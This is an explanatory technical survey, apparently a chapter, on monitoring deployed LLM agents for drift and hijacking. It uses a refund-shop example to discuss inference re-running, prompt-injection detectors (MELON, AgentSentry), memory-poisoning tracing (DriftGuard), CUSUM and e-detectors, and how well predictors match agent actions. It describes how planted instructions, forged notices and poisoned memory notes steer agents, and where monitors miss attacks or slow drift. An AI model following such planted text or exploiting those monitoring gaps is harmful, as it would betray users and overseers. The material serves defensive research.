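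Even with a shared seed, the verifier can end up using different random numbers from the provider. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how some software skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from. If the verifier's software still makes the draw, its later random numbers won't match the provider's. The verifier also needs the weights, so only the provider, or someone it trusts, can re-run a closed model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes that providers instead supply a mathematical proof with each answer, which anyone could check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

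A match is strong evidence that the expected weights, with the expected settings, produced this answer from this input. Anthropic once had a bug that kept its servers from picking the most likely tokens, and it went undetected for weeks while some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Re-running the answers on a correct copy should have exposed it. But a match is not evidence that the model is safe, because the copy will reproduce any faults the agent already had. The copy will also give the same approval after the forged notice from head office, because the notice is part of its input.

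The result also depends on which input the verifier uses. *AEX* (2026) describes software layers between customer and model that may rewrite prompts or insert instructions. An inserted instruction can cause a mismatch if the verifier re-runs the prompt that the shop sent, but not if it re-runs the prompt that the model received.

### Masking the user's task

Context alone can change how a model behaves, even without an attack. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a long coding session at several points, asked a copy of the model an unrelated question from each saved state, and then discarded the copy. They also asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. When asked about its favourite programming language, for example, a model might say it had no preferences after the filler but pick Python after the coding session. Of the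 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much their replies sounded like a standard assistant. Because the weights were the same in both cases, only a copy with a different context could reveal the shift.

Security researchers use the same idea to detect indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise her unread email and one message tells it to forward her latest invoice to a stranger, a hijacked assistant's decision to forward the invoice depends on that message and hardly on her request for a summary.

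1. The agent opens the email and proposes its next tool call, which is to forward the invoice. The software does not carry it out yet.
2. A second run of the same model receives everything that the tools have returned so far, but a neutral task replaces the user's request. The neutral task is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The software stores every tool call that this masked run proposes. It keeps the earlier ones too, because the masked run has no other work to do and may reach the planted instruction several steps before the agent does.
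4. The software turns each call into a short description, and another model converts the descriptions into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar.
5. If the agent's proposed call is similar enough to any stored call (above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical), the software raises an alarm and stops the agent.

Here, similarity between the agent's tool calls and the masked run's is the warning sign. The masked run proposes forwarding the invoice although it never received the user's request, so the request can't be the reason for the call. If the email contains no instructions, the masked run should write a summary and call no tools, so the agent's calls have nothing to match.

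Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attack. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Measure | No defence | MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, average of four types | 16.1% | 0.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, strongest type | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| User's task completed safely under attack, average | 69.1% | 58.8% |
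| User's task completed with no attack | 80.4% | 68.0% |

MELON stops nearly all the attacks, but it also raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms weren't errors, because such requests are real security risks. That may be fair for a personal assistant, but the alarms would be a serious problem for the shop, where nearly every honest ticket contains an outside instruction to refund the customer. A masked run told to carry out any instructions might well approve the refund for the broken kettle, and MELON would then stop a legitimate refund.

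Among 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% worked through the agent's reply to the user, for example by persuading them to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it could not detect these attacks. Masking also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

### Cleaning what the agent reads

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, re-tested MELON on a newer version of the benchmark to compare it with their own method, and found higher false-positive rates for MELON, between 14% and 24% depending on the model. Their method also re-runs the pending step, but in four combinations, pairing the original or a masked version of the user's request with the original or a cleaned version of the tool's output. Masking the request helps to locate passages written to give the agent orders, which ordinary code then cuts out.

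The most informative comparison keeps the user's request and changes only the tool's output. If the agent no longer proposes an action once the suspicious passages are removed, those passages probably caused it, so a difference between the runs is again the warning sign. In the coat example, the agent would approve with the notice from head office and refuse without it, provided the cleaning left the customer's ordinary request in place. AgentSentry also looks for a trend over three successive steps, since planted text may take effect gradually. After an alarm, it continues the task from the cleaned text instead of stopping.

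None of 949 attacks succeeded against any of the three models tested, although with that many trials the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39%. The software intervened wrongly on 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. On longer tasks, where the planted text had to persist through as many as 24 documents or other items, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. In a further test with attacks built to defeat AgentSentry, two succeeded, both by presenting a false recipient as a plain fact. Cleaning removes orders but can't detect false facts. A forged record that dated the coat's purchase to last week would contain no order to remove, and the agent would approve the refund in every run. The extra runs also made harmless tasks take 2.2 times as long.

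### Tracing an action to a memory

Planted text can last much longer than one task if the agent stores it in memory. The agent may then retrieve it weeks later, along with several harmless notes, and the note that looks suspicious isn't always the harmful one. *DriftGuard* gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five notes. One looks odd but has no effect, while another looks routine but makes the agent send the payment details to an attacker. The agent acts differently only if the routine-looking note is changed.

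The method finds such notes by re-running past tasks:

1. Software restores a run to the moment before an action, when the agent had just retrieved its notes (four in the experiments).
2. The agent continues to the end with the notes unchanged.
3. A language model rewrites one note to remove any harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts, and the agent continues again from the same moment with the same seed.
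4. Software records whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
5. The software runs the pair three times and takes a majority vote on each of the four results, then repeats the procedure for the other notes.

Re-running a copy of the agent is far too slow to do while a customer waits, so the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the results. In deployment, that model estimates the probability of each of the four results for every note. If any estimate reaches the threshold, a language model rewrites the note before the agent acts. No copy of the agent runs during this process, so the added delay is about 1.5 seconds per task. Direct re-running would be roughly twenty times slower.

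The defence worked best against notes that stay dormant until a particular topic comes up. On one benchmark, it cut the success rate of these attacks from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised the share of tasks completed from 11.5% to 56.1%. Across all three benchmarks and three kinds of attack, the success rate with the defence never exceeded 6.3%.

Identifying which notes caused the drift was harder. On the most difficult detection benchmark, only about 4% of notes caused drift. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the harmless notes, the model found 55% of the harmful ones, so about one flagged note in five would be harmful. That many false alarms is tolerable when the software rewrites flagged notes automatically instead of sending them to a person for review. But when the researchers lowered the threshold until the software rewrote nearly every note, the agents stopped completing their tasks.

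The re-runs also change only one note at a time. Suppose the refund agent's memory holds two notes with the same false claim, that customers may return coats for a year. Rewriting either note leaves the other in place, so the agent still approves the coat refund and the comparison flags neither note.

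## Measuring divergence over time

So far the shop's monitor has scored each action as one minus the probability the reference gave it. Some other scores also work from a plain log of actions, while others need the full probabilities from both the agent and the reference, which a shop that rents its model may not be able to get.

### Matching actions

The measure that needs the least computation checks whether the agent's action matches the reference's most likely action. Software first has to normalise the two actions. One system might record a refund of "$120.00" on order "#4417" and another a refund of "120" on order "4417", so the software strips the symbols, gives each tool a single name and puts the arguments in a fixed order. The divergence is then 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For the 70-day-old coat, the most likely action is to refuse, so a harmless question scores 1, the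 same as an approval. An agent that chose actions with exactly the reference's probabilities would still mismatch on 12% of such coats.

A looser measure counts any action equivalent to the expected one as a match. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Two actions score 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. Two differently worded requests for a photograph would score 0, while refunds of $40 and $400 would score 1. The monitor still needs only a log, but a person or a program now has to decide which actions are equivalent. If a program treats a refund to the customer's card and a refund to a new bank account as equivalent, the monitor will miss a switch from one to the other.

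TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues' system for learning a profile of normal runs, infers some of these equivalences automatically. It assigns each tool to a level based on where the tool appears in past runs, and tools on the same level may come in any order. It then splits the runs into short chains of calls, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each chain normally occurs. In a clinic, for example, knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis treats a new run as normal if all its chains have occurred before and their conditions hold.

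With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal runs in the clinic and 93.3% in corporate procurement. Liu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but their precision and accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 300 normal runs in each setting, of which the system wrongly flagged about 10 in the clinic and 21 in procurement. At those rates, roughly 3% and 7%, the shop would get between 30 and 70 false alarms a day. In an exercise at a technology company, where staff deliberately attacked a working agent, the system caught 132 of 140 runs with a tampered sequence of steps.

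In these runs, the steps came in the wrong order or under the wrong conditions. An agent that began approving slightly more borderline tickets would use the same tools in the same order, and each of its runs could pass. The change would show only in its approval rate.

### Surprise

If the reference supplies probabilities, the monitor can use surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability q(a) that the reference gave the agent's action a:

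surprise = −ln q(a)

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the coat, a refusal scores 0.13 nats, a question 2.66, and an approval 3.91. Surprise ranks actions in the same order as one minus the probability, but it separates rare actions more widely. Actions with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0002 score 0.98 and 0.9998 on one minus the probability, and 3.9 and 8.5 nats on surprise. Surprise can also be added up over many tickets, because the probabilities of independent events multiply.

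An action with a probability of zero has infinite surprise, so in practice the software sets a minimum probability, such as 0.001, which caps the score at 6.9 nats. Small probabilities are hard to estimate if the reference can only be sampled. A hundred samples are too few to reliably distinguish an action with a probability of 0.02 from one with a probability of 0.002.

Onnes points out that an unlikely action isn't necessarily an outlier, because probabilities shrink as the number of possibilities grows. If the agent can word a polite reply in fifty equally likely ways, each has a probability of 0.02 and a surprise of 3.91 nats, the same as approving the coat. The remedy is to subtract the average surprise of actions drawn from the reference. That average is 3.91 nats for the replies, which leaves zero, but only 0.48 for the coat, which leaves 3.43.

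Surprise can also fall when something goes wrong. If a crude reference includes only the fact that the agent approves 60% of tickets, a healthy agent has an average surprise of 0.67 nats. An agent that approves everything has a lower average, 0.51 nats, so a monitor that checks only for high surprise would miss the change.

### Comparing whole distributions

To detect that kind of change, the monitor has to compare how often the agent takes each action with how often the reference expects it. Write p for the agent's probabilities and q for the reference's. Three common measures are:

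- Kullback-Leibler divergence: D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q
- Hellinger distance: Hel(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a)))

Each sum runs over all the possible actions. All three measures are zero when the distributions are identical. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise from using the reference's probabilities instead of the agent's own. It depends on the order of p and q, and it becomes infinite if the agent ever does something to which the reference gave no chance at all. The other two are symmetric and bounded, with maxima of 0.69 nats (ln 2) and 1. Here they are for two changes in the shop's approval rate:

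| Change in approvals | Kullback-Leibler | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 0.0053 nats | 0.0013 nats | 0.037 |
| 60% to 90% | 0.226 nats | 0.063 nats | 0.255 |

Obtaining p is difficult. Onnes doubts that measures like Kullback-Leibler are of much use to a monitor, because they require either full access to the AI system or running it for every possible outcome. The shop could run its agent a hundred times on each ticket, at a hundred times the price, or it could count actions across many tickets. Similarly, *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether an agent has changed between versions, measures the share of calls that went to each tool within each run, among other things. Counting across tickets avoids the repeated runs but discards the link between ticket and action. If the agent started refusing broken kettles and approved an equal number of worn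 coats instead, the overall approval rate would stay at 60%.

### Actions and situations

All of these measures compare single actions, and the reference predicts each action from what has happened so far, including what the agent has already done. This can hide a change. Suppose the agent asks the customer with the old coat whether it was perhaps already torn when it arrived. The reference had given a question a probability of 0.07, which is not low enough to trigger an alarm. The customer says yes. The ticket now contains a complaint about a torn coat, so the reference gives approval a probability of 0.9, and the agent approves the refund without triggering an alarm. If the reference had handled the ticket itself, it would probably have refused the refund.

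The opposite also happens, as when the agent takes the reference's steps in a different order and ends up in the same place.

Abichandani and colleagues compare where runs lead by starting two independent runs from the same situation s and letting each continue on its own path:

U(s) = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

Here d₀, d₁ and so on are the scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each pair of actions, E is the average over many pairs of runs, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ at 0.9, two runs that agree at the first step, differ ambiguously at the second and contradict each other at the third would score 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26. A small neural network learns to estimate U from the situation alone, so the agent doesn't need to run twice in deployment.

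The two runs in that work come from the same agent, because the aim was to train agents to behave more consistently. A monitor would instead pair the deployed agent's run with one from the reference. If the two ask different questions, the real customer can answer only the deployed agent's, so the reference's run would need a simulated customer, who might reply differently from the real one.

### Adding up the evidence

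A rise in approvals from 60% to 65% leaves no trace on any single ticket. It can be detected only by accumulating evidence, and the standard method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It works as follows:

1. The total S starts at zero.
2. After each ticket, software adds ln [p₁(a) / p₀(a)], where p₀ is the probability of the agent's action when nothing has changed and p₁ is its probability after the suspected change.
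3. If the total falls below zero, software sets it back to zero. Otherwise months of normal behaviour would build up credit that a later change would first have to use up.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the alarm goes off.

If the suspected change is a rise in the approval rate from 60% to 65%, each approval adds ln(0.65/0.60), or 0.080, to the total, and any other outcome subtracts 0.134. While the rate is still 60%, the total falls by an average of 0.0054 per ticket. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.0053 per ticket, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the table.

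That link makes it possible to estimate how long detection takes. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied rules that react as fast as possible for a given frequency of false alarms. If T is the mean number of actions between false alarms and D the divergence per action, the best possible average delay for large T is about

delay ≈ ln(T) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each action after the change supplies D nats on average, and a detector must collect ln(T) nats before stopping to keep false alarms as rare as one in T. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes as close to this limit as any method can when T is very large.

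Suppose the shop accepts one false alarm per 100,000 tickets, or one every 100 days. The logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5. For a rise to 65%, the delay is 11.5 / 0.0053, or about 2,200 tickets, which takes roughly two days. For a jump to 90%, it is 11.5 / 0.226, or 51 tickets, which takes a little over an hour if tickets arrive evenly around the clock. Accepting a false alarm every ten days instead of every 100 saves little time, since the rise to 65% would still take about 1,700 tickets to detect. The size of the change matters far more, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. A rise to only 62.5% would take almost nine days to detect.

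The formula is rough when changes are small. If the shop tuned its CUSUM so that false alarms actually averaged one per 100,000 tickets, it would detect the rise to 65% in about 1,000 tickets rather than 2,200, and the jump to 90% in about 40.

A good reference can shorten the delay much more than this. The calculation above uses only the overall approval rate, but the shop's reference predicts each ticket. For example, about 60% of tickets might be like the kettle, with a 98% chance of approval, and the rest like the coat, with a 2% chance. If all the extra approvals go to coats, their approval rate rises from 2% to about 15%. The overall rate still rises by only five points, but the average divergence is 0.069 nats a ticket, and the same formula gives a delay of about 170 tickets. This assumes that the monitor tests for that particular change.

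CUSUM doesn't help against a single disastrous action, because it works by accumulating evidence over many actions. Each approval adds 0.080 to the total, whether it pays out $12 or $12,000, so reaching the alarm threshold of 11.5 would take at least 144 approvals in a row. The shop therefore still needs its separate threshold for individual actions.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the actions are independent and that their probabilities before and after the change are known. Neither assumption holds for deployed agents. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a language model's interactions form a dependent process, since users respond to earlier answers and tools feed their results back in. At the shop, one bad shipment of kettles produces a run of similar tickets. On a long task, almost every step depends on the ones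 before it.

When decisions on different tickets are dependent, chance runs look like evidence of a change. Suppose the shop's CUSUM has its threshold tuned to one false alarm per 100,000 tickets, but the tickets arrive in groups of five that always get the same decision. The CUSUM counts each group as five separate pieces of evidence instead of one. By a standard approximation, it would then raise a false alarm about every 1,400 tickets, or every day and a half.

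Dependence between tickets is less of a problem if the reference accounts for it. CUSUM doesn't need independent tickets as long as p₀ is the right probability given everything that has happened so far, which the shop's reference is meant to estimate. But a monitor can't reliably detect changes smaller than the reference's errors. If the reference predicts 60% approvals on tickets where the healthy agent has always approved 65%, the total climbs exactly as it would after a real change, and the alarm goes off within days.

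Setting the threshold is also difficult. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), classical methods often set it by assuming that the behaviour before the change is known or has a simple mathematical form, which isn't practical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI.

### Guarantees that survive constant checking

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if it runs once, but a common shortcut is to rerun it after every new observation. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried this shortcut on a language model that grades other models' answers. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another, although nothing in the streams had changed.

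Newer methods allow repeated checking by treating the test as a bet. Suppose the shop starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the agent now approves more than 60% of tickets. Each approval multiplies the money by 0.65/0.60, and any other outcome multiplies it by 0.35/0.40. If the agent still approves 60%, the bets are fair, because 0.6 × 1.083 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 1. Choosing when to stop can't produce an expected profit from fair bets, and the chance that the money ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however often someone checks. Statisticians call the running amount an e-process, which means that it is never negative and that, while nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the shop stops.

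*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) turns this into a way to detect changes that may begin at any time. In one version, the shop stakes a new dollar at every ticket and keeps all its earlier bets running. After n tickets it has put in n dollars, so if nothing has changed, its expected total is at most n dollars. If the alarm goes off only when the total reaches $100,000, false alarms are at least 100,000 tickets apart on average. The proof requires only that each bet is fair or worse given everything so far, so the tickets don't have to be independent.

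The shop also doesn't need to know the new approval rate in advance, because it can split its stake among several possible rates. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) does this for safety incidents, splitting the stake evenly over a grid of possible incident rates above the normal one.

This guarantee slows detection. Shin and colleagues warn that their guaranteed threshold may be very conservative for CUSUM. At the shop, it would be 11.5 on the logarithmic scale. If tickets are independent, false alarms would actually be about 20 million tickets apart, or more than fifty years. Detecting the rise to 65% would then take about 2,000 tickets, twice as many as with a precisely tuned threshold.

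Conformal martingales use the same betting idea but don't need probabilities for the agent's actions. Software ranks each new score, such as a ticket's surprise, among all the earlier ones. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning their order is irrelevant, every rank is equally likely. The software bets that some ranks will come up too often. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the use of conformal martingales to detect departures from exchangeability. But exchangeability can fail even when the agent hasn't changed. Xie considers it hard to justify for deployed language models, where prompts, users and sources all change over time. If unusual returns after Christmas were harder for the reference to predict, they could set off a false alarm.

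A detector can allow for some dependence between outcomes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) includes one for binary sequences in which each outcome depends on the previous one, which would suit an agent whose approvals and refusals come in streaks.

### Moving baselines

Another way to handle harmless change is to keep updating the baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulation where five agents exchanged answers to questions, and the correct answers to some questions changed over time. A monitor with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned the new answers, while one that used only the latest 200 rounds as its baseline raised few.

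The researchers then made one agent start giving useless replies. When the agent changed over 10 rounds, the monitor with the moving baseline clearly detected the change. When the agent took 800 rounds to reach the same rate of useless replies, the baseline moved with it and the monitor mostly missed the change, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. The shop's reference partly avoids it, as long as nobody retrains the reference on the agent's latest decisions.

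### Detection delays in practice

Real detectors are much slower than Lorden's limit. Itkin tested several on detecting when a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit was a delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Most of the gap came from the score they accumulated, which captured less than a quarter of the divergence available in the data.

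Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied CUSUM to language-model agents, using 2,823 runs. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts measurements of the agent's next step, such as its wording and choice of tool, and CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. In runs that continued for at least nine steps after a failure began, CUSUM's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor that judged each step separately. In runs that continued for three steps or fewer, it was only 9 points higher.

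Many failures don't last that long. In a set of 771 failed runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the first error. Dubey's monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The shop can add up evidence across tickets, but an agent that does one long task at a time may finish before enough evidence accumulates.

Every monitor of this kind that Dubey tested also missed slow drift away from the task, even though CUSUM is designed to accumulate small signs. The network predicts each step from the steps just before it, so if the agent drifts gradually, every step looks normal and there is almost no error to add up. Abrupt changes of goal were easier to detect, with detection rates between 66% and 86% on four of the five datasets that contained them.

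The thresholds set for one model didn't work for another. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Alibaba's Qwen and used it on Meta's Llama for the same tasks, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated good runs from bad hardly better than chance (AUC 0.53). Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUC to 0.885. If the shop's provider replaces the model, the shop will have to collect new runs and judge that they are healthy without the monitor's help before it can trust the alarms again.

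## How well a trusted model can predict an agent's actions

CUSUM detects a change quickly only if the reference assigns roughly the right probabilities to a healthy agent's actions. The Autopilot experiment gave some reason to expect this for steering angles. But a language-model agent may have to choose among dozens of tools and fill in names, dates and amounts, so a prediction can be wrong in many more ways.

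### Predicting actions to save time

The best measurements come from work on making agents faster. An agent usually reasons, calls a tool, waits for the result and then reasons again. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to overlap these steps, borrowed from computer processors. While the agent is still reasoning, a faster model guesses its next action, and software starts carrying out the guess. If the agent then chooses the same action, the result is ready or nearly ready; otherwise, the software discards the guess.

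At the shop, the faster model might guess that the agent is about to look up order 4417, and the software would fetch that order early. Fetching order 4471 instead would be no use, so most of these studies count a prediction as correct only if the tool and every argument match.

The reference in a monitor performs nearly the same task, so with a hit rate of 70%, a monitor using exact matching would record a mismatch on 30% of a healthy agent's actions.

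Wrong guesses matter much less when the aim is speed, because each one wastes only a little computing. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Speculate with Memory* that guessing is worthwhile at any accuracy above about 5%. Engineers therefore use small, quick predictors. A monitor could use a slower, more accurate one, so the published hit rates are probably lower than the best a reference could achieve.

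### A small predictor for a larger agent

Xu, Zhang and colleagues report the most detailed results in *LEAP* (October 2026). They predicted the actions of Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, using a predictor with 0.6 billion, about one-fiftieth as many.

1. The agent works through a set of training tasks, and software records each situation and the action the agent chose.
2. Software normalises every action.
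3. The researchers train the small model to output the action directly, without the agent's reasoning.
4. On new tasks, the small model receives the agent's real history up to each step and predicts the next action.

Each benchmark had between 900 and 1,300 recorded actions, and training took minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows how often each predictor matched the agent's action exactly. In the last two columns, the predictor is the agent's own model, first without step-by-step reasoning and then with it.

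| Benchmark | Agent's work | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Agent's model, no reasoning | Agent's model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | Choosing tools for a plan | 12.8% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| TaskBench | Planning tool calls with arguments | 25.0% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| τ²-bench | Handling telecom support tickets | 8.0% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| BFCL | Calling functions during a conversation | 2.0% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 91.9% |

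Training greatly improved the small model's predictions. On the support tickets, the trained small model predicted the agent's actions much better than the agent's own weights did without reasoning. A larger predictor with 4 billion parameters did better still, matching between 70% and 80% of actions. The test sets are small, and the BFCL figures come from 99 decisions in only ten tasks.

The predictor learned habits specific to the agent. When Xu and colleagues trained it on each benchmark's official solutions instead of the agent's actions, its hit rate fell from 75.2% to 69.9% on TaskBench and from 66.7% to 50.5% on BFCL. The training situations also changed, which may explain part of the drop. For the shop, this suggests that a model of what the agent has actually done would make a better reference than a model of the returns policy, as long as the agent's past behaviour was acceptable.

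Collecting enough records might not take long. One test began with an untrained predictor and retrained it as the agent worked. The predictor's hit rate on OpenAGI reached 53% after 25 tasks, 67% after 75 and 74% after 250. The shop's agent handles 250 tickets in six hours.

### Unfamiliar work

A good part of this accuracy comes from action sequences repeated from the training data. Of the 63 OpenAGI test tasks, 40 required a sequence that also occurred in training. The small model matched 82.2% of the agent's actions on those tasks and 64.5% on the other 23. The agent's own model, when run again, still matched 96.2% of the actions on the unfamiliar tasks, so they weren't inherently much harder to predict. Longer training raised the small model's score on familiar sequences to 86.4% and lowered it slightly on unfamiliar ones.

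The predictor did far worse when the agent's job changed. When trained on OpenAGI, it matched 29.6% of actions on TaskBench, and when trained on TaskBench, it matched 23.3% on OpenAGI, although both benchmarks involve planning. An untrained model matched 25.3% on TaskBench and 13.3% on OpenAGI. In every other transfer between benchmarks, the predictor scored within about four points of the untrained model.

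If the shop gave its refund agent a new task, such as booking repairs, the old reference would probably be close to useless for that task. Divergence would jump on the first day even if the agent did the task perfectly.

### Stronger agents

The agents in *LEAP* are mid-sized open models, including Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. The trained 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Gemma's actions 64% to 80% of the time. Results for stronger commercial agents are lower, but those predictions were made under worse conditions.

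Ye and colleagues report predicting up to 55% of next actions in chess, where GPT-5 with little reasoning guessed the moves of GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning. The predictor had three guesses per move, and a prediction counted as a hit if any of them was right. In simulated retail support, the hit rate was 22% to 38%. There the predictor also had to guess the customer's next message, whereas a monitor can read it.

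Li and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4 as the agent on four of their six benchmarks. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a cheaper model predicted 12.7% of the agent's actions, and 19.9% once it could look up similar past cases and its own earlier mistakes. The best predictor they tried reached about 30%. These predictors, too, had to guess the result of the agent's current step before guessing its next action. On two web-browsing benchmarks, the agent was GPT-5-mini and the predictor only had to guess the action. The best predictors there got 17% and 24% of actions right, partly because browsing actions contain arbitrary numbers that identify items on a page.

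None of these commercial agents had a predictor trained on its actions the way *LEAP* trains one. Untrained predictors did just as badly on Qwen3-32B, so the low figures don't show that stronger agents are less predictable. They also don't show that training would raise the hit rate to 70%.

Another approach is to train an agent to predict its own actions. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two agents of 4 billion parameters each to do this, and they predicted 61% and 66% of their next tool calls exactly. Smaller models from the same families, without this training, predicted 4% to 33%. A monitor must use a frozen copy of the agent as its predictor, because retraining the agent could otherwise change the predictions too.

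Predictions were also more accurate when the agent succeeded at its task. With memory, Li and colleagues' predictor matched 34.6% of actions on successful question-answering runs and 18.5% on failed ones. A monitor will therefore find some mismatches because the agent is struggling with a task, even though its objective hasn't changed.

### How often an agent repeats itself

Even a perfect reference can't predict the agent's random choices. Suppose the agent, given the same ticket repeatedly, approves it 80% of the time and refuses it 20%. The best single guess is "approve", which matches 80% of the time. An independent second run of the agent matches only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because it also refuses 20% of the time. A simple model that has learned the agent's usual choice can therefore match the agent more often than an exact copy does.

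This may explain why, on the support tickets, Xu and colleagues' larger trained predictors matched more of the agent's actions (68.1% and 69.5%) than the agent's own model did with its reasoning included (65.0%). However, the agent made its original choices at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers reran it at zero, which switches off random choice, so the 65.0% doesn't show how often the agent repeats its actions under the same settings. On the two planning benchmarks, random choice was off in both runs, and the agent repeated about 97% of its actions.

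Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove all the variation. The agent made identical decisions every time when it ran alone on the same setup. But when the server processed several of its requests together, tiny rounding differences changed at least one decision on almost every support ticket, and only 1.3% of whole runs matched. When the server processed one request at a time, 8 of 20 runs matched. The shop's provider will normally process many customers' requests together, so the shop should expect some of this noise at any temperature.

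Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured the variation in stronger models. Four agents each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7, using three tools: search, document retrieval and answer submission. The table gives the average number of different action sequences per question. The figures for a temperature of zero come from a smaller test of 20 questions, each run five times.

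| Agent | Sequences in ten runs, temperature 0.7 | Sequences in five runs, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 2.3 |

The noise floor also varies from task to task. When an agent used at most two different action sequences on a question, its answers were correct 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more, accuracy was 41% to 65%, partly because hard questions cause both variation and errors. So a single threshold for all tickets would produce most of its false alarms on the difficult ones. The shop could run its agent several times on a sample of old tickets to see which kinds it handles consistently, and set a looser threshold for the rest.

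### Tools and arguments

Agents are more consistent in which tools they use than in the arguments they pass to those tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, from April 2026, measured both in 1,140 runs, with six models attempting each of 19 tasks ten times. It compared the order of the tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. On a scale where 1 means identical, this score averaged 0.87. The proportion of arguments that two runs had in common at the same step averaged 0.69, and fell to 0.52 on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

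Predictors also get the tool right more often than its arguments. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3-32B just as it began to reason and made it predict its next tool call. Across five benchmarks, it predicted the correct tool 75% to 99.6% of the time, judged by the call it eventually made, but got all the arguments right only 8% to 84% of the time.

A monitor that compared only the tools would therefore have a much lower noise floor. In the April study, differences in the sequence of tools predicted whether a run would fail, but differences in arguments didn't. Many of the argument differences were trivial, such as a different date format or search phrase. But a refund agent's arguments include the amount and the account that receives the money. The shop could require a close match on those two and ignore the wording of the agent's messages.

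A reference predicts the agent's actions more accurately when it can also read the agent's reasoning. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the share of calls it predicted with exactly the right arguments rose from 7.6% at the start of the reasoning to 61% when four-fifths of it was complete and 97.5% at the end. But a reference that read the agent's reasons for approving a late coat would predict the approval too, just as the frozen copy did after reading the forged notice. Withholding the reasoning gives the shop a more independent check but produces more mismatches.

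### A task of 100 steps

The trained small model failed to predict about 36% of the agent's actions on the support tickets. Those tickets took 14 steps on average, so an unchanged agent would produce about five mismatches per ticket. The table extends the calculation to a task of 100 steps, assuming that the model's accuracy stays constant and that mismatches are independent. The normal range is two standard deviations either side of the average.

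| Hit rate | Average mismatches | Normal range | Chance of no mismatch |
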